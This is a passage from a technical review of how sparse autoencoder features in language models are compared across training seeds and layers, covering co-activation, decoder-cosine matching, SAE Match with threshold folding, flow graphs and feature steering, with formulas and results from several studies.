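English: s − m − m = s − 2m, which is negative

A ReLU turns the negative score into 0, so this feature is active only on French. The encoder vector u₁ − u₂, with the same bias, gives a feature active only on English. An ordinary ReLU SAE can therefore contain both, along with two more features that reconstruct the u₂ part. The two encoder vectors are perpendicular, so comparing them would show a difference that can't be seen in the decoder vectors. This is a good reason to treat a feature as an encoder and decoder vector together, as Liu and Deng do.

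Conversely, two features can have a decoder cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1. Suppose x = s·u₁ + s·u₂, where one feature has decoder vector u₁, another has u₂, and both have activation s. A trained SAE would be unlikely to keep exactly this pair, because a single feature with decoder vector (u₁ + u₂)/√2 would give the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two. Features that usually but not always occur together could come close to these values.

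This matters for ablation but not for steering. The French and English features are interchangeable as steering vectors, because the researcher chooses where to add them. But ablating either feature affects the model's output only on text in that feature's language.

### What later layers do with a direction

If an ablation is small, its effect is roughly δᵢ ≈ −zᵢJvᵢ, where J is the Jacobian of everything between this layer and the output. If J is also the same for every token, it can come outside the averages, and the causal similarity becomes

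E[zᵢyⱼ] (Jvᵢ · Jwⱼ) / (√(E[zᵢ²] E[yⱼ²]) ‖Jvᵢ‖ ‖Jwⱼ‖) = ρ · cos(Jvᵢ, Jwⱼ)

Linearised causal similarity is therefore co-activation times a reweighted cosine. The reweighting gives the most weight to directions that strongly affect the output and none to directions that later layers don't use. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation, and it is 0 for two features that are never active together, whatever their directions.

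The reweighting can also make two features' effects much more or less similar than their decoder vectors. Perpendicular decoder vectors have identical effects if J maps them to the same output change. Conversely, decoder vectors along u₁ + 0.1u₂ and u₁ − 0.1u₂ have a cosine of 0.98, but they can have opposite effects. If J maps u₁ to zero, only the u₂ components affect the output, and these have opposite signs, so ablating the two features changes the output in exactly opposite directions.

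| Example | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Linearised causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, French tokens and English tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions, same tokens, same output change | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly parallel directions, same tokens, shared part ignored | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

The last example looks contrived, but later layers do ignore most directions, as Fernando and Guitchounts' measurements in Llama suggest.

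A constant Jacobian is a strong assumption. Attention, normalisation and the MLPs' nonlinearities all make J depend on the text, so the formula is most plausible close to the output, where only the final normalisation and the output weights remain. When J varies, it can't be taken outside the averages, and the two factors no longer separate. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a weaker limit still holds, in which the linearised causal similarity can't exceed a version of co-activation that weights each token by how strongly the output responds there. Treating a whole ablation as a small change adds a further error that grows with the square of the feature's activation, so the approximation is least reliable for strongly active features, which are often the ones researchers want to ablate.

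### How much SAEs of the same layer disagree

A random seed sets the weights from which SAE training starts. The standard test of reproducibility is in Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

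Only 42 percent of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30 percent were. The unshared fraction fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

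Later results are more detailed and somewhat more favourable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs (stable), and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent (unstable). This criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

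Stability depends heavily on the SAE design. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 layer 7 at similar sparsity:

| Design and average number of active features | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty, 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU, 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| TopK, 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 0.892 |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. But ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, so a high match rate doesn't by itself make one SAE better than another.

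Unstable features matter less than stable ones. They are active less often and tend to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. A raw percentage of unmatched features therefore overstates how much of the activation two SAEs describe differently.

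### Why training gives different features

One explanation is that the data allow several equally good dictionaries, like the two sets of four features that each cover the months on a circle. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The unstable features in GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They don't recur individually, but the region they span in one SAE accounts well for the unstable features of another. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

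Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, list the conditions under which two training runs must converge on the same features. Both runs must have the same objective, have enough data for the sample to represent the whole, and reach the best solution, which must be unique apart from the order of the features. The months example breaks the uniqueness condition. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to training that settles in one of many local optima. Both explanations could be true. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) supports a role for training. It reports that solving for each input's feature activations individually, instead of with an ordinary encoder, makes dictionaries more consistent across seeds in both vision and language models. If a different method finds more consistent features in the same activations, the model can't be responsible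 for all of the disagreement.

The amount of training data also has a large effect. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For one TopK variant, the shared fraction was 2 percent after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these amounts of data, so an SAE can reconstruct well without having found the same features. More training doesn't remove the problem completely, since the unstable fraction in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8 percent even after ten billion tokens.

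Two features with a moderate cosine can respond to unrelated text. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' matched pairs, one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Their average encoder and decoder similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6, and both pairings matched the same two features. This confirms that random vectors are too lenient a baseline, since they almost never reach such a cosine. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe also have the same feature number in both SAEs. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights and that some matched vectors may be similar for that reason.

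The features an SAE learns depend on the content of its training text as well as the quantity. An SAE trained only on children's stories is unlikely to learn a feature for court citations, and changing the dataset can reduce the overlap between two SAEs' features more than changing the seed does. The choice of tokens within one dataset also has an effect. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on activations selected to be as far apart as possible, which favoured long vectors. These SAEs reconstructed typical activations less well than SAEs trained on a random sample of the same size, but automatic descriptions of their features were more accurate in 79 percent of comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues cite evidence from Cho and colleagues that training on text generated by the model itself improves agreement across seeds.

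### Ablating a feature and its match

Matching vectors matter to most researchers only if the features also do the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether they do by ablating a feature, separately ablating its match from another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. The models were the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn pictures into vectors, so the results may not apply to language models.

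Li used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines to find the matches, and scored each pair by its output error:

output error = Σ‖δ_match − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from ablating the original feature, δ_match is the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match would just pass if ablating it changed the output in the same direction as ablating the original, but by half as much. Across three combinations of model, layer and SAE width, 12, 41 and 70 percent of 2,560 matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none passed.

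Another control reproduces the French and English example in trained SAEs. Li copied each SAE, kept all its decoder vectors and reassigned its encoder vectors to different features. Every feature then had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 sampled pairs passed in any of the three settings.

Comparing encoder vectors as well helps a lot. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, the usual threshold, but in the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above the threshold failed. A stricter rule, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, misclassified only 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, mostly by rejecting pairs that passed.

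Li's layer rule does better by comparing what the two features add at the layer itself. Let c be the decoder cosine, ρ the co-activation, and r the typical size of the match's activations divided by that of the original's. The squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the original contribution, is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

The layer rule predicts a pass if this value is at most 0.25, and it was wrong for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. Li added the rule after seeing the first results, so the original comparison favours it, but its advantage held up on new images and on a new sample of features. The rule is also fast, adding about 0.01 seconds per pair in the middle layer of DINOv2, compared with about 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

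The formula gives a check on the customary 0.7 threshold for decoder cosine. For given values of c and ρ, the error reaches its minimum of 1 − c²ρ² when r = cρ. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the layer error is at least 0.51 even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Reducing the error to 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. This follows from geometry, so it applies to language models too. A cosine of 0.7 may be enough to identify related features, but not to treat one as a replacement for the other.

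Two contributions can agree at the layer but differ at the output. Li found one pair with a layer error of only 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images. The later layers must have responded strongly to the small difference between the two contributions, as a reweighted cosine allows.

### Why one-to-one matching fails in principle

Matching features with the Hungarian algorithm assumes that each feature in one SAE has exactly one counterpart in the other. Feature splitting makes this false even when both SAEs describe the same activations perfectly, because a broad feature in one SAE corresponds to several narrow features together in the other. If the two SAEs have equal numbers of features, the algorithm must also pair the leftover narrow features with unrelated ones.

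In an idealised model by Suvorikova and colleagues, each narrow feature has the same decoder vector as the broad one and takes over part of its tokens. Every decoder cosine is then 1, so decoder cosine can't reveal the split. The co-activation between the broad feature and a narrow one is √q, where q is the narrow feature's share of the broad feature's total squared activation. It is 0.71 for each half of an even two-way split and 0.32 for each part of an even ten-way split. A co-activation threshold of 0.5 would reject all ten parts, although together they match the broad feature exactly.

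Absorption gives a mixture of full and partial matches. Suppose that the "short" feature has absorbed part of the "starts with S" feature in only one of the two SAEs. Let φ be the absorbed share of the general feature's squared activation. In a second idealised model, the co-activations are:

| | "Starts with S", with gap | "Short", with absorbed part |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S", complete | √(1 − φ) | √φ |
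| "Short", alone | 0 | 1 |

If φ is 0.2, the two general features have a co-activation of 0.89, and a one-to-one rule pairs them correctly. But the rule leaves out the co-activation of 0.45 between the complete general feature and the other SAE's "short" feature, which now covers a fifth of the complete feature's inputs.

The natural remedy is to match a feature to several others in different proportions, which Suvorikova and colleagues do with optimal transport. They give each feature a weight proportional to its average squared activation, then redistribute the weights of one SAE over the features of the other so as to minimise a total penalty, which is higher for moving weight between features with low co-activation. In the idealised models, this recovers the shares q and φ. In the children's story model, 98.75 percent of the weight of one feature for words like "mom" and "dad" went to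 a single feature from another seed, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the receiving feature's weight. The first feature is close to being part of the second, a relation that a single similarity score can't show. These fractions depend on the text and on a smoothing parameter, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that they don't establish that two features have the same meaning or effect.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matched features whether or not they required one-to-one pairs. Li also tried replacing each feature with several features from the other SAE. In the most favourable setting, a weighted combination of all of them passed for 1,852 pairs, compared with 1,790 for the single match. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with weak single matches, and the combination rescued at most 11 of them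 in any setting. If simple splits caused most of the failures, it should have rescued many more. Both results concern SAEs of equal width at the same layer, where one would expect the least splitting.

### A baseline for comparisons between layers

A poor match between layers does not by itself show that the features changed, because SAEs trained on the same layer also disagree. In GPT-2 layer 7, about 75 percent of features match between two SAEs trained from different seeds. If 60 percent matched between layers 7 and 8 by the same criterion, that would be only 15 percentage points below the within-layer rate, and it would not show that the other 40 percent had changed. A cross-layer study therefore needs a baseline of SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds, with the same width, sparsity and training data as the SAEs it compares across layers.

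The baseline has to cover each layer separately. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features generally become more stable with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though some Pythia models behave differently. If cross-layer matches also improve with depth, part of the improvement could come from more reproducible SAEs rather than from the model changing its directions less. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures that would suit this baseline: the average of each feature's highest absolute cosine, the fraction of features for which that cosine exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter shared fraction.

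A shared random seed can make features from different layers look more similar than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Features in neighbouring layers may therefore match partly because they began as the same vector. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this contributed to the good matches Balagansky and colleagues reported between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Using an SAE with a different seed would remove this effect, but public suites usually provide only one seed, so researchers would have to train another SAE themselves.

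Another approach is to train several SAEs per layer and follow only the stable features, which reappear in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues report that in GPT-2, most features with a match in the next layer are stable. If a feature appears in nearly every run at layer 7 but has no counterpart in any run at layer 8, the model has probably changed how it represents the concept, since SAE training is unlikely to explain the difference. This approach leaves out the unstable features, some of which may be different descriptions of a region that both layers share.

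## Matching features by their weights

SAEs trained on the same layer don't learn all the same features, which limits how many features any method can match across layers. Within that limit, comparing weights directly is a sensible first method, and it often works between nearby layers.

The main advantage of matching features by their weights is that it needs no text. For two SAEs with 16,384 features each in Gemma 2 2B, computing every cosine between their decoder vectors takes about 620 billion multiplications, which one graphics processor can do in seconds. Estimating co-activation requires running the model and both SAEs over a large corpus, and rare features need the most text. A feature active on one token in a million is active only about 100 times in 100 million tokens, but a researcher can compare its decoder vector immediately. The result also doesn't depend on the researcher's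 choice of corpus.

Matching features in adjacent layers are likely to have high cosines, since the concept directions in Oskin's models had an average cosine of about 0.87 from one layer to the next. In models of that size, the best match among 16,384 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.14. A feature's true counterpart one layer away should therefore be easy to distinguish from unrelated features, though not always from closely related ones.

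### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed this idea into a method they call SAE Match. They assume that the SAEs at two layers contain largely the same features in a different order, so matching them means finding the right reordering, or permutation. Let π(i) be the layer-B feature paired with feature i at layer A. In its simplest form, SAE Match chooses π to minimise the total squared distance between paired decoder vectors:

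Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − w_π(i)‖²

Each term expands to

‖vᵢ − wⱼ‖² = ‖vᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖² − 2 vᵢ · wⱼ

A permutation uses every vector exactly once, so the squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the dot products, which equals the sum of the cosines if all the vectors have length one.

A linear assignment solver, such as the Hungarian algorithm, computes the matching from the matrix of all dot products. The result can differ from nearest-neighbour matching because two features at one layer can't be matched to the same feature at the other. If the French and German features at layer A are both closest to the French feature at layer B, one of them has to be matched to a different feature. The full version of SAE Match adds the squared distances between encoder vectors and between biases to the same total.

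The solver pairs every feature, even where no good match exists, so a researcher still has to check the distance or cosine similarity of each pair. Ghosh and colleagues point out that agreement between the encoder and decoder assignments does not replace this check.

### Threshold folding

Balagansky and colleagues move each feature's JumpReLU threshold θᵢ into its weights before matching, a step they call folding:

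eᵢ → eᵢ / θᵢ

bᵢ → bᵢ / θᵢ

vᵢ → θᵢvᵢ

θᵢ → 1

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and a score of 5 on some token. Before folding, it adds 5vᵢ to the reconstruction. After folding, its score is 2.5, still above the new threshold of 1, and its decoder vector is 2vᵢ, so it adds 2.5 × 2vᵢ = 5vᵢ. The folded vector θᵢvᵢ is the smallest contribution the feature can make when active, so we can get some indication of the feature's scale from the vector's length without running the model.

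Folding only rescales each decoder vector by a positive number, so every cosine stays the same. Squared distances do change. If the original decoder vectors have length one, the folded squared distance is

θᵢ² + θⱼ² − 2θᵢθⱼ cos(vᵢ, wⱼ)

Take a layer-A feature with a threshold of 2 and two candidates at layer B. Candidate P has a cosine of 0.9 and a threshold of 3, and candidate Q has a cosine of 0.8 and a threshold of 2:

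P: 4 + 9 − 2 × 2 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.2

Q: 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

P has the higher cosine, but Q has the smaller folded distance, so folding reverses the choice.

SAE Match matches all features at once, so the result also depends on which other features could be matched to P and Q. Suppose a second layer-A feature has a threshold of 3 and a cosine of 0.9 with P and 0.85 with Q.

| Pairing | Total cosine | Total folded squared distance |
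|---|---|---|
| First feature with P, second with Q | 1.75 | 2.2 + 2.8 = 5.0 |
| First feature with Q, second with P | 1.70 | 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 |

Folding reverses the choice here too, and pairs the features whose thresholds are equal.

Balagansky and colleagues justify folding by pointing out that activation vectors get longer with depth and the average threshold grows with them. But uniform growth can't change which decoder vectors a full assignment pairs. The squared lengths again add up to a constant, so the solver in effect maximises the sum of the cosines, each weighted by the product of the two thresholds. Doubling every threshold at layer B doubles every term in this sum, so the best permutation stays the same. Any benefit for the decoder assignment must come from differences between the thresholds of features in the same layer.

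The evidence for folding is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues found that folding increased both the share of matched pairs that a language model judged to have the same meaning and the probability that paired features were active together. Folding also lowered the squared error of the matches, but this result was guaranteed because they measured the error on folded weights, and the folded method minimises exactly that error.

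A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), matched features in layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B and used the matches to predict the later activations from the earlier ones. Folding had almost no effect on the permutation, except when the matching included the encoder biases. Giving each feature its nearest neighbour by decoder cosine similarity explained more variance than any of the permutations. Folding did help convert activations from one layer's scale to the other's. For example, if a feature with a threshold of 2 has an activation of 6, and its match has a threshold of 3, the folded version adds 9 times the match's decoder vector instead of 6 times.

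### Results in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match mainly on residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. Their main test compared the descriptions that GPT-4o had generated for matched features on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini rated each pair of descriptions as "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings from 100 chains of matched features, each spanning 16 layers.

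Almost no pairs in the early layers were rated "same", and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. The SAEs they used average 141 active features per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, so a one-to-one match between neighbouring layers leaves some active features unmatched. Choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the explained variance. But the SAEs from layer 6 to layer 24 all average between 69 and 83 active features, so uneven sparsity can't explain the low agreement between layers 6 and 10.

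They also suggest that early features are harder to describe. In support of this, matched features in the early layers had a low but nonzero probability of being active together, so some of those matches had predictive value despite their different descriptions. Larger changes of direction in early layers, like those Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama, could also contribute.

To study sparsity separately, Balagansky and colleagues compared five SAEs of different sparsity at each of layers 20 and 21. Matched features predicted the later activations best when about 70 features were active per token. SAEs with fewer active features reconstructed the activations less accurately. With more than 100, matching all the active features became harder, and wrong matches added noise. The best number may differ at other layers or in other models.

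They also tested which weights matter, using layers 19 and 20. Judged by how often paired features were active together, matching by decoder vectors alone worked about as well as the full method, but matching by encoder vectors alone worked poorly. This is possibly because an encoder vector has to separate its feature from the others in its dictionary, so it may change when those features change, even if the concept's direction stays fixed. Folding may partly explain why decoder-only matching performed so similarly to the full method. When thresholds are above 1, folding lengthens decoder vectors and shortens encoder vectors, so the decoder term dominates the total squared distance. Encoder vectors can still be useful as a second check. In Li's same-layer experiments, requiring a high encoder cosine as well as a high decoder cosine removed many bad matches.

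### Matching over longer distances

Researchers can match features between distant layers directly or in short steps. To do it in steps, they match layer A to layer B and layer B to layer C, then compose the two permutations. If feature 12 at layer A matches feature 840 at layer B, and feature 840 matches feature 31 at layer C, the composition pairs feature 12 with feature 31.

Balagansky and colleagues tried both approaches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Similarity between the descriptions of matched features declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Composed matches were adequate over short distances, especially in later layers, but became worse than direct matches as the distance grew.

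In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) used SAE Match and nearest decoder cosine as baselines for their own method, which compares the contexts in which features fire. For each combination of layers, they sampled 100 feature pairs, had a language model describe both features in each pair, and counted how often the model judged the descriptions similar.

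| SAEs and layers | Nearest cosine, direct | Nearest cosine, composed | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 6 | 66% | – | 56% | – |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 11 | 20% | 8% | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 0 and 11 | 12% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 12 and 13 | 20% | – | 17% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 12 and 25 | 10% | 9% | 7% | 11% |
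| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 0 and 25 | 8% | 4% | 8% | 5% |

In GPT-2, both methods work fairly well between adjacent layers and poorly over six or more. The low figures for adjacent layers in Gemma come from MLP outputs, which have no skip connection between them. If the MLP at layer 12 adds a French vector to the residual stream, the MLP at layer 13 doesn't have to add it again. The Gemma results therefore don't contradict the better ones for the residual stream, though the two are also hard to compare because they come from different models.

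Composing matches across layers lowers accuracy about as much as accumulated errors would. If each step from layer 5 to layer 11 were right 66 percent of the time, and errors were independent, all six steps would be right about 8 percent of the time, and Cao and colleagues measured 8 percent for nearest cosine. The same calculation gives only 1 percent for the 11 steps from layer 0, compared with a measured 5 percent. Some of the agreement at that distance could be due to chance, because two unrelated features sometimes have similar descriptions.

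A chain of matches can also end at a different concept because the model gradually changed the original one. This isn't a matching error, and researchers who study how features develop may want to find such changes. But comparing only the two ends of a chain can't distinguish a real change from a series of small matching errors.

### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matches by using them to replace a layer. They encoded the activations at layer t, moved each feature's activation to its match at layer t+1, and decoded the result with the later layer's decoder vectors:

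x̂(t+1) = Σᵢ zᵢw_π(i) + c(t+1)

The model then skipped the computation between the two points and continued from this approximation. From layer 10 onwards, this made next-token prediction only slightly worse. The drop was smallest on ordinary web text, and prediction of computer code suffered at the last layer.

This is not strong evidence that the matched features are interchangeable, because a simpler procedure does at least as well. Balagansky and colleagues also passed the layer-t reconstruction straight to the next layer, without matching any features. Folded matching only equalled this baseline in the later layers and did worse in the early ones. Much of the success in skipping a layer therefore comes from the similarity between adjacent residual streams. Replacing each decoder vector with a nearby one preserves that similarity, whether or not the two features represent the same concept.

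Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that prediction loss is a poor measure of match quality. One method they tested between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 chooses matches by estimated influence. Only 9 percent of its matches had similar descriptions, compared with 66 percent for nearest cosine. Yet replacing features with their matches gave nearly the same loss for both methods, 3.785 for estimated influence and 3.774 for nearest cosine.

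### Flow graphs

Matching features between consecutive residual streams shows whether a similar direction was already present, but not whether the attention or MLP block added a new one. Laptev and colleagues therefore compare each residual-stream feature at the output of layer L with the features of three other SAEs, which cover the previous residual stream, the layer's MLP output, and its attention output. They compute the feature's highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in each SAE, giving the scores s(R), s(M), and s(A), respectively. They then classify the feature by which scores are high.

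| s(R) | s(M) and s(A) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer ("translated") |
| High | At least one high | Carried over and changed by a block ("processed") |
| Low | At least one high | Added by a block ("newborn") |
| Low | Both low | Not explained by cosine |

What counts as a high similarity differs from layer to layer. The method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, and unlike SAE Match, it lets several features share the same one. All the SAEs must use the same coordinates. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work on 2,048-dimensional vectors, before the attention block converts its output to the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs.

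Repeating the comparison backwards through the layers gives a flow graph, which shows a feature's apparent ancestors and where blocks contributed to it. One graph ends at a layer-24 feature for particle physics. Its ancestor at layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the closest feature in the previous residual stream, one for dark matter detection, and 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and classification. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as the MLP processing an existing feature, but low similarity to the residual stream feature and high similarity to the MLP feature fit "newborn" at least as well.

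The start of the same graph shows the risk of always accepting the nearest neighbour. The layer-0 ancestor has the description "elements that indicate neglect or care in familial relationships", which has no obvious connection with particle physics. A backward search returns an ancestor at every layer unless the researcher sets a minimum cosine. Laptev and colleagues used a minimum of 0.5 when they built graphs for one of their steering experiments.

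A feature can also look new because of the SAEs rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of the same layer differ considerably in the features they learn, so the previous layer's SAE may have failed to learn the feature, which makes s(R) low even though the concept was already there. Feature splitting can also lower the score. Counting the "newborn" features at a layer is therefore likely to overestimate how many concepts appear there for the first time.

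Laptev and colleagues checked the cosine scores against activations on web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. For each feature active on a token, they recorded which of its three nearest matches were also active. Features whose MLP match was active tended to have high MLP scores, and the same held for the other sources, so cosine was informative about co-activation. In later layers, more features had only their residual-stream match active, as expected if the model forms fewer new features there. But in Gemma, the most common outcome overall was that none of the three matches was active. A feature's active matches could also change from token to token, even though its cosines are fixed.

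Another test was to remove a match's contribution from the activations and check whether the later feature switched off. Removing the nearest match generally worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest, although the choice mattered less when the match came from an MLP or attention SAE alone. This is evidence of a real effect, but a high cosine similarity already makes some effect likely. The skip connection would have carried the subtracted vector forward, so removing it directly lowers the score of any later feature whose encoder vector points the same way.

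### Steering with matched features

If a flow graph identifies the same concept at several layers, changing all those features together should influence the model's output more reliably than changing one. In their first steering experiment, Laptev and colleagues tried to remove scientific concepts from text that Gemma 2 2B generated after the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". They started with ten relevant features, built flow graphs from them, and rescaled the resulting features in the activations:

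h → h + (r − 1) Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ

Setting r to 0 removes the features' contributions, and a negative r reverses them. GPT-4o mini rated the generated text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the topic. The final score was high only if the text was coherent and avoided the topic.

Using features from the flow graphs gave better scores than using only the original ten, and the choice of r mattered less. Changing the features at all layers up to a given depth worked better than changing them at one layer. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes disturb the activations less than a single large one.

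Laptev and colleagues then tried to introduce topics into text that began "I think", starting from layer-12 features for anger, mental health, weddings and religion. Steering at several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller test with features for research methodology, steering at layer 5 worked best, though none of the original features were in that layer. The researchers caution that they hadn't properly tuned the settings for that test.

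These results show that flow graphs can find useful features for steering. They are weaker evidence that the matches are correct, because Laptev and colleagues read the descriptions and kept only features that remained relevant to the topic. A stronger test would add the original features' decoder vectors at the same layers for comparison. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, a layer-28 vector steered about as well when added at earlier layers, so the original vectors might work as well as the matched ones. Another control would add an unrelated feature at the same strength, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does.

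Flow graphs may also help explain unexpected steering results. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a layer-12 feature for London made the model write about fashion shows and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues traced the feature backwards and found fashion-related features in earlier layers. They suggest that the London feature inherited some of this meaning. This is plausible, but they examined the graph already knowing what the steering had produced. The explanation would be more convincing if they had used graphs to predict side effects before steering.

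### Agreement between descriptions

Most of the evidence that weight matching finds features with the same meaning depends on a language model comparing the features' descriptions. This can make matches look better than they are, because many features have similar descriptions. In the particle-physics graph, seven of the eight residual-stream features from layer 8 to layer 15 have descriptions that include the words "particle physics". If a layer has several such features, a method could match the wrong one and still pass the test.

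The rating instructions also allow fairly loose matches. In one example Balagansky and colleagues gave the judge, "words related to data labeling and classification" counts as a match for "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format". Features with these descriptions could easily be active on different words. The test would be easier to interpret if it included randomly chosen pairs, and pairs of different features on the same topic, to show how often the judge accepts a wrong match.

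Comparing descriptions is also likely to miss real matches. Two descriptions of the same feature can emphasise different details, and a vague description of an early-layer feature may not resemble a precise description of its later counterpart. Descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations can also miss what it does at weaker ones. They also don't show what happens when a researcher adds the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* draws this distinction between an "activation regime" and a "causal axis".

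Better descriptions wouldn't solve the problems with matching by weights. Folding corrects for differences in scale but not for rotation. It also adds no information about context, so French and English features that share a decoder vector and an activation threshold still have identical decoder vectors after folding. One feature can also influence another even when their cosine similarity is low. Droste and colleagues found that most of the strong causal links they tested in Pythia-160M fell below the usual cosine threshold.

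## Matching features by the contexts in which they fire

If a feature at layer 5 and a feature at layer 20 are both active on French text and on little else, they probably represent the same concept, even when their decoder vectors point in different directions. Checking this requires running the model on text. Weight matching avoids that step, but it requires a concept to keep its direction from one layer to the next.

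### Token positions as a common index

Every layer of a model processes the same tokens and has one activation vector for each. A researcher can therefore describe each feature by a list of its activations, one per token, and compare lists from different layers entry by entry. In the earlier example of a block that swaps the coordinates for French and code, the two French features have identical lists even though their decoder cosine is 0.

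Features can also be matched this way between models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, with features from Pythia-160M, which has 768. Cosine similarity is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions, but the features' activations can still be compared token by token. The two models only need to share a tokenizer, because otherwise token 37 could be a different piece of text in each.

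### Co-activation between adjacent layers

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues compared every feature in GPT-2 small with every feature in the next layer. The model has 12 layers, and the public SAEs they used have 24,576 features each, which makes about 6.6 billion pairs. They ran 10 million tokens of mixed text through the model and computed four measures for each pair.

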